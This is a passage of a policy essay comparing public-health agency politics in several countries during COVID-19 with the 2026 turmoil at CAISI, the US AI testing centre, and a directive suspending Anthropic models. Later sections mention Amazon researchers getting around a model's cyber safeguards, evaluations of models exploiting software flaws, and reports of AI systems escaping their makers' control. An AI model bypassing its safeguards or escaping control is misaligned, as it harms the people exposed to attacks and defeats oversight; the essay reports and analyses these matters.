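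Mysheika Roberts, the Columbus health commissioner, also told the *Post* that she could no longer close a restaurant with a hepatitis A outbreak. But the act allows orders against a business with a documented case in the building. She may have had more power than she thought, or her lawyers may have read the act cautiously. Elizabeth Platt, who runs Temple's research on these laws, expects this kind of confusion in other states and told NPR that officials will lose time working out what they are allowed to do.

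### Which limits the arguments support

Supporters of the laws have a good case about emergencies that last for months. Ohio's emergency had run for a year when Senate Bill 22's sponsor, Rob McColley, argued that the state had let its governor and health department make laws. In the Ohio Senate's *President Huffman Announces Passage of Legislative Oversight of Health Orders* (2021), Senate President Matt Huffman noted that most states already let legislators end an emergency after a certain time. Many opponents of the laws accept part of this argument. The Network for Public Health Law called it reasonable for legislators to revisit emergency laws after such a pandemic. Lindsay Wiley, a health law scholar whose principles for reform Moran-McCabe and Baumle recommend, wants renewable time limits. In Stein's *Weakened public health powers could hamper states' outbreak responses* (2026), James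 Hodge, the public health law professor, said he was "fine with" new accountability for closures and quarantine.

This argument supports time limits and letting legislators end an emergency after a month or so. The governor can still act on the first day, and legislators then have to vote on how much schooling or income to give up for fewer infections, a value judgement for which voters can hold them accountable. In Kentucky, a restriction lapses if legislators don't act, even if they are out of session or avoiding an unpopular decision. If an order instead stands until legislators cancel it, deadlock can't end it, but a governor with a few allies in the legislature can keep it going. Ohio's act combines the two approaches. The seven-day limit in ALEC's model is much harder to defend, since a legislature could hardly meet and learn enough about a new disease in that time.

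Georges Benjamin, who heads the American Public Health Association, objects to giving a committee decisions that had belonged to an official with a legal duty to protect health. His objection is strongest against laws that require approval before an order takes effect. Eric Holcomb, Indiana's Republican governor, vetoed his state's law partly because local health officers had needed to act fast early in the pandemic. West Virginia's law largely avoids this problem because a rule can take effect immediately and elected officials review it afterwards.

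Accountability is a weak argument for banning particular measures, because such bans apply from the first day of an emergency and bind elected governors as well as appointed experts. Trent Garner, who co-sponsored the Arkansas mask ban, instead argued that families should decide for themselves. Legislators were entitled to take that view of COVID-19 after living through it, but North Dakota's ban covers any disease, including tuberculosis and infections not yet known. Preemption also fits poorly with the case for elected control when it overrides elected city councils and county commissioners.

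The case against the laws is strongest where they limit ordinary disease control. Quarantining a few people after exposure to measles restricts far fewer people than closing a city's schools, and it is useful only if done within days. An official could confine someone without good reason, but a quick hearing would protect against that. Kansas's 2021 law gave people who objected to the governor's emergency orders a hearing within 72 hours. Montana instead removed the power to quarantine people who had been exposed. Karen Sullivan, the health officer for Butte-Silver Bow, said her department would have to rely on "morality and goodwill" against measles and whooping cough.

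A ban can also outlast the problem it was meant to address. In 1989, during the AIDS crisis, Oregon's legislature stopped employers from requiring health workers to take an HIV vaccine if one ever became available. No HIV vaccine arrived, but in 2021 the law prevented Oregon from requiring health workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Wayne Fawbush, the former Democratic senator who sponsored the law, told KFF Health News that he would not have pushed it through had he known.

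## Why the outcome differed in other countries

In the summer of 2020 the Pew Research Center asked people in 14 wealthy countries whether their government had handled the coronavirus well. About 95% of Danes, 94% of Australians, 88% of Germans and 71% of Swedes thought so, but only 47% of Americans and 46% of Britons did. Despite this dissatisfaction, most Britons still trusted their government's two leading scientific advisers that winter.

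### "Following the science" in Britain

British ministers took scientific advice mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose outside experts were mostly unpaid. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, passed its advice to ministers, who made the decisions. Both men were civil servants, so unlike the director of the CDC, they did not owe their posts to the governing party.

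Ministers often talked as though the advisers made the decisions. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) that they used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. She criticizes the phrase because ministers were also weighing the economy and what the public would tolerate, and because SAGE's advice was a consensus among experts who often disagreed. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told her he had seen the limits of the phrase after a conversation with Whitty on 28 February, before any of those press conferences. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, defended it by saying that scientists advised and politicians then decided.

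In the United States, Trump contradicted his health agencies. British ministers instead deflected responsibility onto their advisers, which also led the public to blame scientists for political choices. In October 2020 the government justified a second lockdown partly with draft worst-case scenarios, which estimated what could happen if nobody acted. When deaths stayed far below those levels, newspapers and some politicians mistook the scenarios for failed forecasts and attacked the modellers.

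Some advisers needed police protection. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and his deputy Jonathan Van-Tam received threats to cut his family's throats. Hallett thinks "following the science" may have contributed to the abuse. That is plausible but hard to show, since the advisers were constantly on television and would have been targets anyway.

The advisers had also made errors. Vallance admitted that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could time restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable first wave, according to the BBC. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020.

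### What SAGE published, and whom Britons trusted

By custom, SAGE's minutes stayed secret until an emergency was over, so ministers were asking people to accept severe restrictions based on advice the public could not read. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which gave its advice in public. The UK Government released the first SAGE papers on 20 March 2020, the names of most participants on 4 May and all the minutes on 29 May. By the end of April 2021 it had published 684 papers and sets of minutes.

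Vallance, who had pushed for publication, told Hallett it should have started at once. Whitty agreed that publishing should be the default but worried that people who were named might face threats. The government did not publish its economic advice, of which there was little. The Treasury had no model of what a lockdown would cost, and in October 2020 Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". The public could read the epidemiologists' case but not the economic one, which made it look as if science alone had settled the matter.

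In a King's College London survey of 4,860 UK residents in late 2020, 62% trusted Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, on the pandemic, and 60% trusted Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser (*Coronavirus*, 2021). No one else in the survey was trusted by a majority across the UK, although the leaders of Scotland and Wales were trusted by majorities in their own nations. Tracking surveys by Cambridge's Winton Centre found that trust in scientists held fairly steady while trust in politicians fell sharply. In eight rounds of a survey in England, between 28% and 44% of respondents trusted the government to control the virus, with higher trust among Conservative supporters (Boehm, *Public trust in the government*, 2023).

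Openness probably helped the scientists, but it can't be the whole explanation. Wales published nearly all its advisory group's papers from May 2020, while Scotland's group published summaries of its meetings but almost none of its papers. Yet people in both countries trusted their own country's leaders.

Party did affect how Britons saw the experts. In another King's College London survey, Conservative voters were especially likely to blame failures on the government's scientific advisers (32%) and Public Health England (23%). YouGov has found that trust in academics and scientists is highest among Labour and Liberal Democrat voters and lowest among supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party.

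Hallett recommended that, in an emergency, governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice unless there is a good reason not to. The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed, but left it to "the government of the day" to weigh the risks. A future prime minister could therefore again keep SAGE's advice secret for weeks without breaking any law.

### The abolition of Public Health England

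Public Health England was an executive agency, legally part of the health department, so ministers could close it without an act of Parliament. It developed a coronavirus test quickly in January 2020 but could then process only 400 to 500 a day. Testing outside hospitals stopped on 12 March. The agency had been slow to accept offers of help from university laboratories, and the department took over the testing strategy that month.

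In August 2020, staff at Public Health England learned from *The Sunday Telegraph* that the government was abolishing the agency. The part that dealt with infectious disease joined the new contact-tracing service in what became the UK Health Security Agency, and a separate office took on health promotion.

*Public health by organizational fix?* (Weale, Hunter and colleagues, 2023) compares two explanations and finds neither adequate. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, maintained that the agency was brilliant at science but could not work at scale. Most public health leaders thought ministers were using it as a scapegoat, and pointed out that it had not been designed or funded for mass testing. Weale and colleagues had 13 interviews and no access to the internal documents, so they could not determine ministers' motives.

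The agency's failure on testing is a weak reason for abolishing it in August, because by then another organization had been running mass testing for months. Ministers also seem not to have known what they wanted instead. According to the *Financial Times*, they paid the consultancy McKinsey more than half a million pounds for six weeks' work on the new body's "vision, purpose and narrative".

Hancock said he wanted to copy Germany's Robert Koch Institute. He was presumably thinking of its focus on epidemics, since the institute was no more independent of ministers than the agency he was closing.

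### Germany's crisis-team minutes

The Robert Koch Institute (RKI) is Germany's federal public health institute. It published case numbers, guidance and an official rating of the risk from the virus, while the chancellor and the heads of the state governments negotiated and announced restrictions. The health ministry supervises the institute's professional work as well as its budget. In an interview quoted by Multipolar, an online magazine hostile to the restrictions, ministry official Hans-Ulrich Holtherm confirmed that he supervised the institute during the pandemic.

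Multipolar sued for the minutes of the crisis team at Germany's Robert Koch Institute (RKI) and published them in March 2024. *Veröffentlichung der Protokolle des Robert-Koch-Instituts zum Corona-Krisenstab*, a parliamentary question by Schneider, Sichert and colleagues from the far-right AfD, counts more than 200 documents with over a thousand passages blacked out. An entry from March 2020 shows that the institute planned to raise its risk rating once a certain person gave the signal, but the name was missing. Multipolar suspected an order from outside the institute. Karl Lauterbach, the health minister, replied that the RKI had "worked independently of political instruction", according to *RKI-Protokolle veröffentlicht*.

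The blacked-out name was that of the RKI's own vice-president, Lars Schaade. By redacting it, the institute's lawyers had made an ordinary internal decision look like a secret order. The RKI released *RKI-Protokolle zu Corona weitestgehend ungeschwärzt veröffentlicht*|largely unredacted minutes in May, but in July a journalist published a leaked set that ran to 2023. Junge Welt's *RKI-Protokolle* (2024) reported that Wolfgang Kubicki, deputy leader of the liberal FDP, which was then in government with Lauterbach's party, responded by accusing Lauterbach of telling untruths and demanding consequences.

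Better evidence of interference appeared that November. The broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported on emails from February 2022 in which RKI president Lothar Wieler told Lauterbach that the institute wanted to lower its rating from "very high" to "high" because Omicron caused milder disease. Lauterbach reportedly blocked the change for months. He was entitled to keep restrictions in place if he thought them wise, but the rating appeared under the RKI's name, so Germans took it for the institute's own judgement.

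The RKI kept its tasks and its place under the ministry. A parliamentary commission is still examining the pandemic, and the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 18. Sitzung* (2026) lists Lauterbach and Wieler among the experts at the commission's March hearing.

Trust in German science rose early in the pandemic and then partly fell back. In the Wissenschaftsbarometer, a regular national survey, 46% of Germans trusted science and research in 2019, 73% in April 2020, 60% that November and 55% in 2024. The survey doesn't measure trust in the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), but it shows no collapse in trust in science after the RKI's minutes came out.

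### Sweden and Denmark

Sweden's constitution bars ministers and parliament from telling a public authority how to decide a particular case or apply a law. The government can still give an authority general instructions and appoint its head. But ministers usually leave expert questions to the experts, and in 2020 they let the Public Health Agency lead the response. Its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became the public face of a policy that kept shops, restaurants and most schools open.

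Sweden's government-appointed Corona Commission had counted more than 15,000 COVID-19 deaths by its final report in February 2022. It approved of relying mainly on voluntary measures, through which Swedes "retained more of their personal freedom" than people in many other countries (Euronews, 2022). But it concluded that Sweden should have acted earlier and more forcefully in February and March 2020, and that the agency had been wrong to dismiss masks indoors. When the agency recommended masks on public transport in December 2020, many people ignored it, according to Lokmat Times. Even so, Bloomberg's *Swedish Covid Inquiry Finds Fault With Nation’s Initial Response* (2022) notes that Sweden's excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 was among the lowest in Europe.

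The commission criticized ministers for "too one-sided a dependence" on the agency and for not seeking other experts' views. Ministers began trying to lead only at the end of October 2020. The Local reported that Lena Hallengren, the health minister for most of the pandemic, rejected the criticism. The agency's independence protected its findings from politicians, but it also let politicians avoid their job of deciding how much risk to accept.

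In Denmark, politicians led the response. The Danish Health Authority answers to the health ministry. On 11 March 2020, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced that schools would close and most public employees would be sent home, describing this as the authorities' recommendation. An inquiry for the Danish parliament later found that the Health Authority had not recommended such a broad shutdown and that the prime minister's office had driven the decision. Frederiksen had good reason to be cautious, but she used the experts' authority to justify a political decision, much as British ministers did.

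Danes continued to trust their government during the pandemic. Parliament approved the emergency powers unanimously the day after Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced the lockdown. Eurofound, an EU research agency, found that trust in the Danish government rose between the summer of 2020 and early 2021, to 7 on a ten-point scale, while the average elsewhere in the EU fell from 4.6 to 3.9. By early 2021, the government had ordered farmers to kill all their mink for fear of a mutated virus, then admitted that it had no legal authority to order the killing of healthy herds.

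Surveys in Denmark and Sweden between March and June 2020 found that Danes consistently trusted their government and health authorities more than Swedes trusted theirs. Trust was linked to political ideology from the start in Sweden, but only later in Denmark. Ipsos polls for the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* showed that the share of Swedes who trusted the country's Public Health Agency fell from about two thirds in October 2020 to about half in December, as a second wave filled hospitals.

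The political scientists Petersen and Bor attribute Denmark's success to mutual trust between citizens and authorities, though Petersen was advising the government. The share of Danes with high or moderately high trust in their national government fell five percentage points between 2021 and 2023, to 44%, according to the OECD (2024).

Neither Sweden nor Denmark abolished its public health agency. Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, left his post in 2022. In January 2021, Sweden's parliament gave the government temporary powers to close businesses. Also in 2021, Denmark passed an epidemic law that let a majority on a parliamentary committee block major restrictions. Some US states gave legislators similar vetoes, but the Danish parties had agreed on theirs together.

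### Australia's new agency

Australia entered the pandemic without a national disease control agency. Chief health officers advised the federal and state governments, and in some states they also issued public health orders. From March 2020 the prime minister and the state premiers, who came from both main parties, met as a "national cabinet" and announced many decisions jointly. Australia closed its borders early, and few Australians died of COVID-19 in 2020.

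In the Scanlon Foundation's social cohesion survey, the share of Australians who trusted the federal government always or most of the time rose from 36% in 2019 to about 55% in 2020, but was back at 36% by 2023. Between 2020 and 2023, Melbourne and Sydney went through long lockdowns and states quarreled over closed borders.

The Australian government's COVID-19 Response Inquiry reported in October 2024 that conflicting advice and secrecy about the modelling behind major decisions had damaged trust, according to InSight+ (2024). It called on governments to publish the advice behind their policies and said a national centre for disease control would help people trust that advice.

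The Australian Centre for Disease Control began in interim form inside the health department in January 2024. Parliament established it in law in 2025, and it opened as a separate agency on 1 January 2026. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 19, 2025-26* describes it as an independent body. The law gives its director-general independence in preparing advice, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Australia to establish independent Centre for Disease Control* (2025). It also provides for publishing that advice, according to the Australian CDC's *Legislation and transparency*. The term of Zoe Wainer, the first permanent director-general, runs to February 2031.

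Australian law protects the experts' advice, but governments still decide on closures and quarantine, so the value judgements remain with politicians. The law will make it harder for them to misrepresent what the experts told them. No serious epidemic has yet tested the arrangement.

### Which conditions seem to matter

| Country | Agency's legal position in 2020 | Openness of advice | Who announced decisions | Agreement between parties |
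|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Advisers without powers; an agency inside the health department | Secret at first, mostly public by June 2020 | Ministers, with advisers beside them | Labour backed most restrictions; the main rebels were Conservatives |
| Germany | Under ministry supervision | Daily data, but minutes secret until 2024 | Chancellor and state leaders | Main parties mostly agreed; the AfD did not |
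| Sweden | Protected by the constitution | Frequent agency briefings | Mainly the agency | An early truce broke down by the summer |
| Denmark | Under the health ministry | Unclear what the agency had advised | Prime minister | Unanimous at first, with disputes later |
| Australia | No national agency | Much modelling unpublished | Prime minister and premiers | Both parties' leaders in one cabinet |

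Legal independence did not keep trust high. Sweden's agency was the most independent but became controversial early, while Denmark's had little independence and remained broadly trusted. Independence does more to limit what ministers can do to an agency. Hancock could not have closed Public Health England so abruptly if Parliament had created it by statute, and Lauterbach could not have delayed the RKI's risk rating if the law had reserved that decision to the institute.

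Secrecy did less harm at the time than one might expect, since Danes and Australians trusted governments that withheld a lot of information. In Germany the harm came later, when a redacted name added to suspicion four years after the event.

Agreement between the parties fits the pattern best. In the spring of 2020, the parties agreed most in Denmark and Australia, which also had the highest approval. In Britain the opposition also supported the scientists, so voters of neither main party heard their leaders attack the scientists. Zaller's account of partisan cues would predict this. But agreement may also result from success, because an opposition has less to attack when few people are dying, and Denmark and Australia both had mild first waves.

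Denmark and Sweden also started with unusually trusting populations. Around three quarters of Danes and more than six in ten Swedes told the World Values Survey and its European counterpart that most people can be trusted, compared with about four in ten Britons, Germans and Americans. The largest study of such differences, by Thomas Bollyky, Erin Hulland and colleagues in *The Lancet* in 2022, covered 177 countries up to September 2021. Countries with more trust in government, and especially more trust between people, had fewer infections. The model implied that there would have been 13% fewer infections worldwide if every country had Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40% fewer if every country had its level of trust between people.

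Those estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which the study could not establish. Trusting countries also tend to have less corruption and better public services. Albæk's *High levels of trust in Denmark may have contributed to saving lives* reaches a similarly cautious conclusion for Europe. The *Lancet* study found no meaningful link between infections and official scores for pandemic preparedness. In 2019 the best-known preparedness index ranked the United States first in the world and Britain second.

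A comparison of these five countries can't show which condition caused the outcome to differ, because they differed in all the ways listed in the table and in how many people died. The surveys also covered different subjects: a named adviser in Britain, science in Germany, and the government in Denmark and Australia. None of the five had a leader who spent months publicly attacking the government's own health experts. Brazil would be a closer match for the United States in that respect. President Jair Bolsonaro dismissed his health minister, Luiz Henrique Mandetta, in April 2020 after they quarrelled publicly over social distancing.

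## What has happened to government AI testing bodies so far

Between April and November 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its findings. Congress did not vote on these changes. They had more to do with a dispute between the Trump administration and the AI company Anthropic, and with growing alarm about what the newest models could do in a cyberattack, than with CAISI's own conduct. CAISI had made no public error comparable to the CDC's faulty test kits, and it had no power to issue orders.

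### A director for four days

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a report for the conservative Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) writes that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but said the department had decided to go in a different direction. By Mitchell's account, Burns was still going through the hiring process.

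*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared it a risk to the military supply chain. Not every agency shared this hostility, since the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model at the time.

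Burns's past work is a plausible reason for his removal, though the department did not give it. There was also a reasonable case for choosing someone else, because a director who had just left Anthropic would have had a conflict of interest when testing its models. Fall was a credible choice, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. No law protects CAISI's director from dismissal, so the administration did not need a reason to remove Burns.

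Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The department gave no explanation.

### Executive Order 14409 and the halt to publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second system for testing frontier models and put security agencies in charge of it. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other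 trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

The order does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies only have to consult its parent body, NIST, along with several White House offices. Another clause states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, provides no new money and leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part. Many of the details the agencies filled in were still confidential in August, according to Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026).

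There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which has far more experience with cyberattacks than CAISI and can use secret intelligence. But nobody outside the government can check a classified benchmark. The order's testing also covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't replace CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons.

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the *Journal*'s account, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.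 Some people in the administration thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

The security argument is strongest for details that would help an attacker, such as a way around a model's safeguards that the developer has not yet fixed. Test scores help an attacker much less. UK AISI published success rates on its hardest set of cyber tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology site. CAISI could likewise have published scores and kept its methods secret.

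The CDC ignored the political appointee Paul Alexander when he told it to stop publishing in August 2020, but CAISI mostly did as it was told. Cairncross had much more authority than Alexander and a better reason. But the CDC's weekly report also had decades of history and many readers who would have noticed its absence, while CAISI was less than three years old.

### The directive that took two models offline

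Anthropic released two versions of one new model on 9 June, the day of the *Journal*'s report. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations, for finding and fixing software weaknesses. The US and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

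Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government heard about it. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the shutdown as the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

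The two sides disagree about how dangerous the Amazon technique was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more powerful version's full cyber abilities. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique only got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tried, including several less capable ones, could write the same code.

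Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, but its claim is specific enough for someone with the Amazon report to test. The administration made its case mainly through anonymous officials, who also accused the company of brushing off their concerns. One official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to a *Politico* report relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

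The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Just Security, a site on national security law, explains that export law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence, and that the department has done so fairly regularly for computer chips going to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls Lutnick's use of export law unprecedented because he applied it to people merely using a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners from all countries and did not specify the military use to be prevented. The letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which seems to fit better.

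Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the directive a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts.

The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside the testers and substantial computing power for government research. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026)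 calls the result a "fragile truce" and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, a plan that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted.

The directive is the closest any government action on AI has come to an emergency health order. Like the CDC's ban on evictions, it applied an existing law in a new way, and officials acted quickly because they feared serious harm. But the CDC published its order and its reasons, so landlords could challenge both, while Anthropic's customers could not read the letter that had cut off their access. The directive lasted 18 days, and the CDC's ban lasted most of a year.

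Lutnick's letter also changed what "voluntary" meant to developers. Ten days earlier, the executive order had said that its testing scheme should not be read as mandatory licensing. Lutnick used a different law, so he did not break the order, but the effect was close to mandatory licensing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes his letter as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could spread to other companies. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to set out a fair and open process for doing so.

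### What CAISI had to do with it

CAISI seems to have had little influence on the directive, although its own department issued it. According to Transformer, Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his staff had apparently tested it days before it went offline. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to restore access. CAISI also had little influence when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

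When the controls ended, Lutnick cited an evaluation by the export-control bureau, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The public learned CAISI's opinion from Anthropic, which wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic may have reported this accurately. But because CAISI was not publishing, readers had to rely on the company under test and could not check whether the testers had also found something less flattering. If CAISI already thought the old safeguards were strong on 12 June, the government took Fable offline against the judgement of its own testers, but Anthropic does not say when CAISI ran the tests.

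CAISI's marginal role did spare it some trouble. Officials had presented the 2020 order expelling migrants as the CDC's scientific finding, but nobody presented the June directive as CAISI's, so people who lost access to Fable had no reason to blame CAISI.

### Letters from both parties

The first protest came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, who wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) agreed with the administration that AI models posed security risks and welcomed the NSA's part in testing them, but asked the officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His argument was mostly about competition with China. CAISI had found serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and American businesses could avoid those models only if they knew about the flaws.

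Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April announcement, as Mitchell quotes it, had introduced him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but CAISI still had none in November.

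On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, sent Lutnick a letter that gives two versions of Fall's departure (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna writes in one passage that Fall "resigned" and in another that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both him and Burns. The evidence that Fall was ousted is weak, because the Transformer and *Wall Street Journal* articles Khanna cites for it both appeared before Fall left. Fall may have had private reasons to go, or have found the job impossible once others were making the decisions, but there is no public evidence for either explanation.

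Khanna also asked why CAISI had stopped publishing, why the testing agreements had disappeared from the website and whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to do that research and publish it "as appropriate". Khanna requested answers by 1 September.

Budd valued CAISI as a resource for American companies, and both men worried about losing information on Chinese models. Neither defended CAISI as a check on those companies. That made it easier for members of opposing parties to support the small office, but it also makes their letters weak evidence that either party would defend CAISI if it published something damaging about an American model.

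### The report that came out anyway

CAISI still published some findings. On 23 July, six weeks after the *Journal*'s report, NIST's website carried a joint assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested whether the model could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

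The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to break into. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

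The security argument would seem to rule out publishing cyber results like these, which include average scores for the best American models. So the June instruction was either narrower than the *Journal*'s account suggests or open to exceptions. UK AISI's involvement may have helped, since the British institute also put the assessment on its own website.

The assessment contains nothing about propaganda or censorship, which fits Khanna's complaint. But this is weak evidence that CAISI had dropped the subject, because the testers described their work as preliminary and had a British partner with its own priorities. CAISI's earlier reports were broader. Its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, covered software engineering, science and mathematics as well as cyber skills.

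If CAISI keeps publishing reports on Chinese models but not on American ones, readers will have good reason to suspect that it publishes only what suits American industry. One joint assessment is too little evidence to show that it has such a policy. But CAISI's duties already include promoting US companies' interests abroad, so it would struggle to dispel the suspicion.

### Closer to the White House

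In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He put four officials in charge, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group has no authority from Congress (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it depends on the president's continued interest even more than CAISI does.

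The Force is supposed to carry out the pact with six developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Such a body would need someone outside the companies to check its work, and CAISI has the staff to do it. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

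On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

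Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might get findings changed or toned down to please the technology industry. The public evidence so far shows that CAISI withheld findings, but none of it shows that anyone altered a result. The informal arrangement makes alteration harder to detect. No document sets out what the White House office may ask for, and if a tester softened a sentence after a phone call, investigators would have no record of it. In 2020, much of the evidence of pressure on the CDC came from appointees' emails.

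Other people think the change could help CAISI by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because its place deep inside the Commerce Department gave it little influence in June. Advisers whom the president's staff knew and consulted might have persuaded them that the Amazon technique was minor, or confirmed that it was serious. But prominence would help CAISI's findings reach the public only if the White House also let it publish, which it had not done by the time of the report.

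### How the British institute compares

UK AISI has much more money than CAISI and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The ratios differ because Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI this year, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both estimates imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

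UK AISI and CAISI have similar access on paper, since both test models with the companies' consent and examined Fable before its release. UK AISI appears to have achieved more with that access. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Companies decide what goes into those documents, and CAISI may have shared its findings in confidence, so the comparison could understate its work. Transformer also describes CAISI's small team as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The team includes Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

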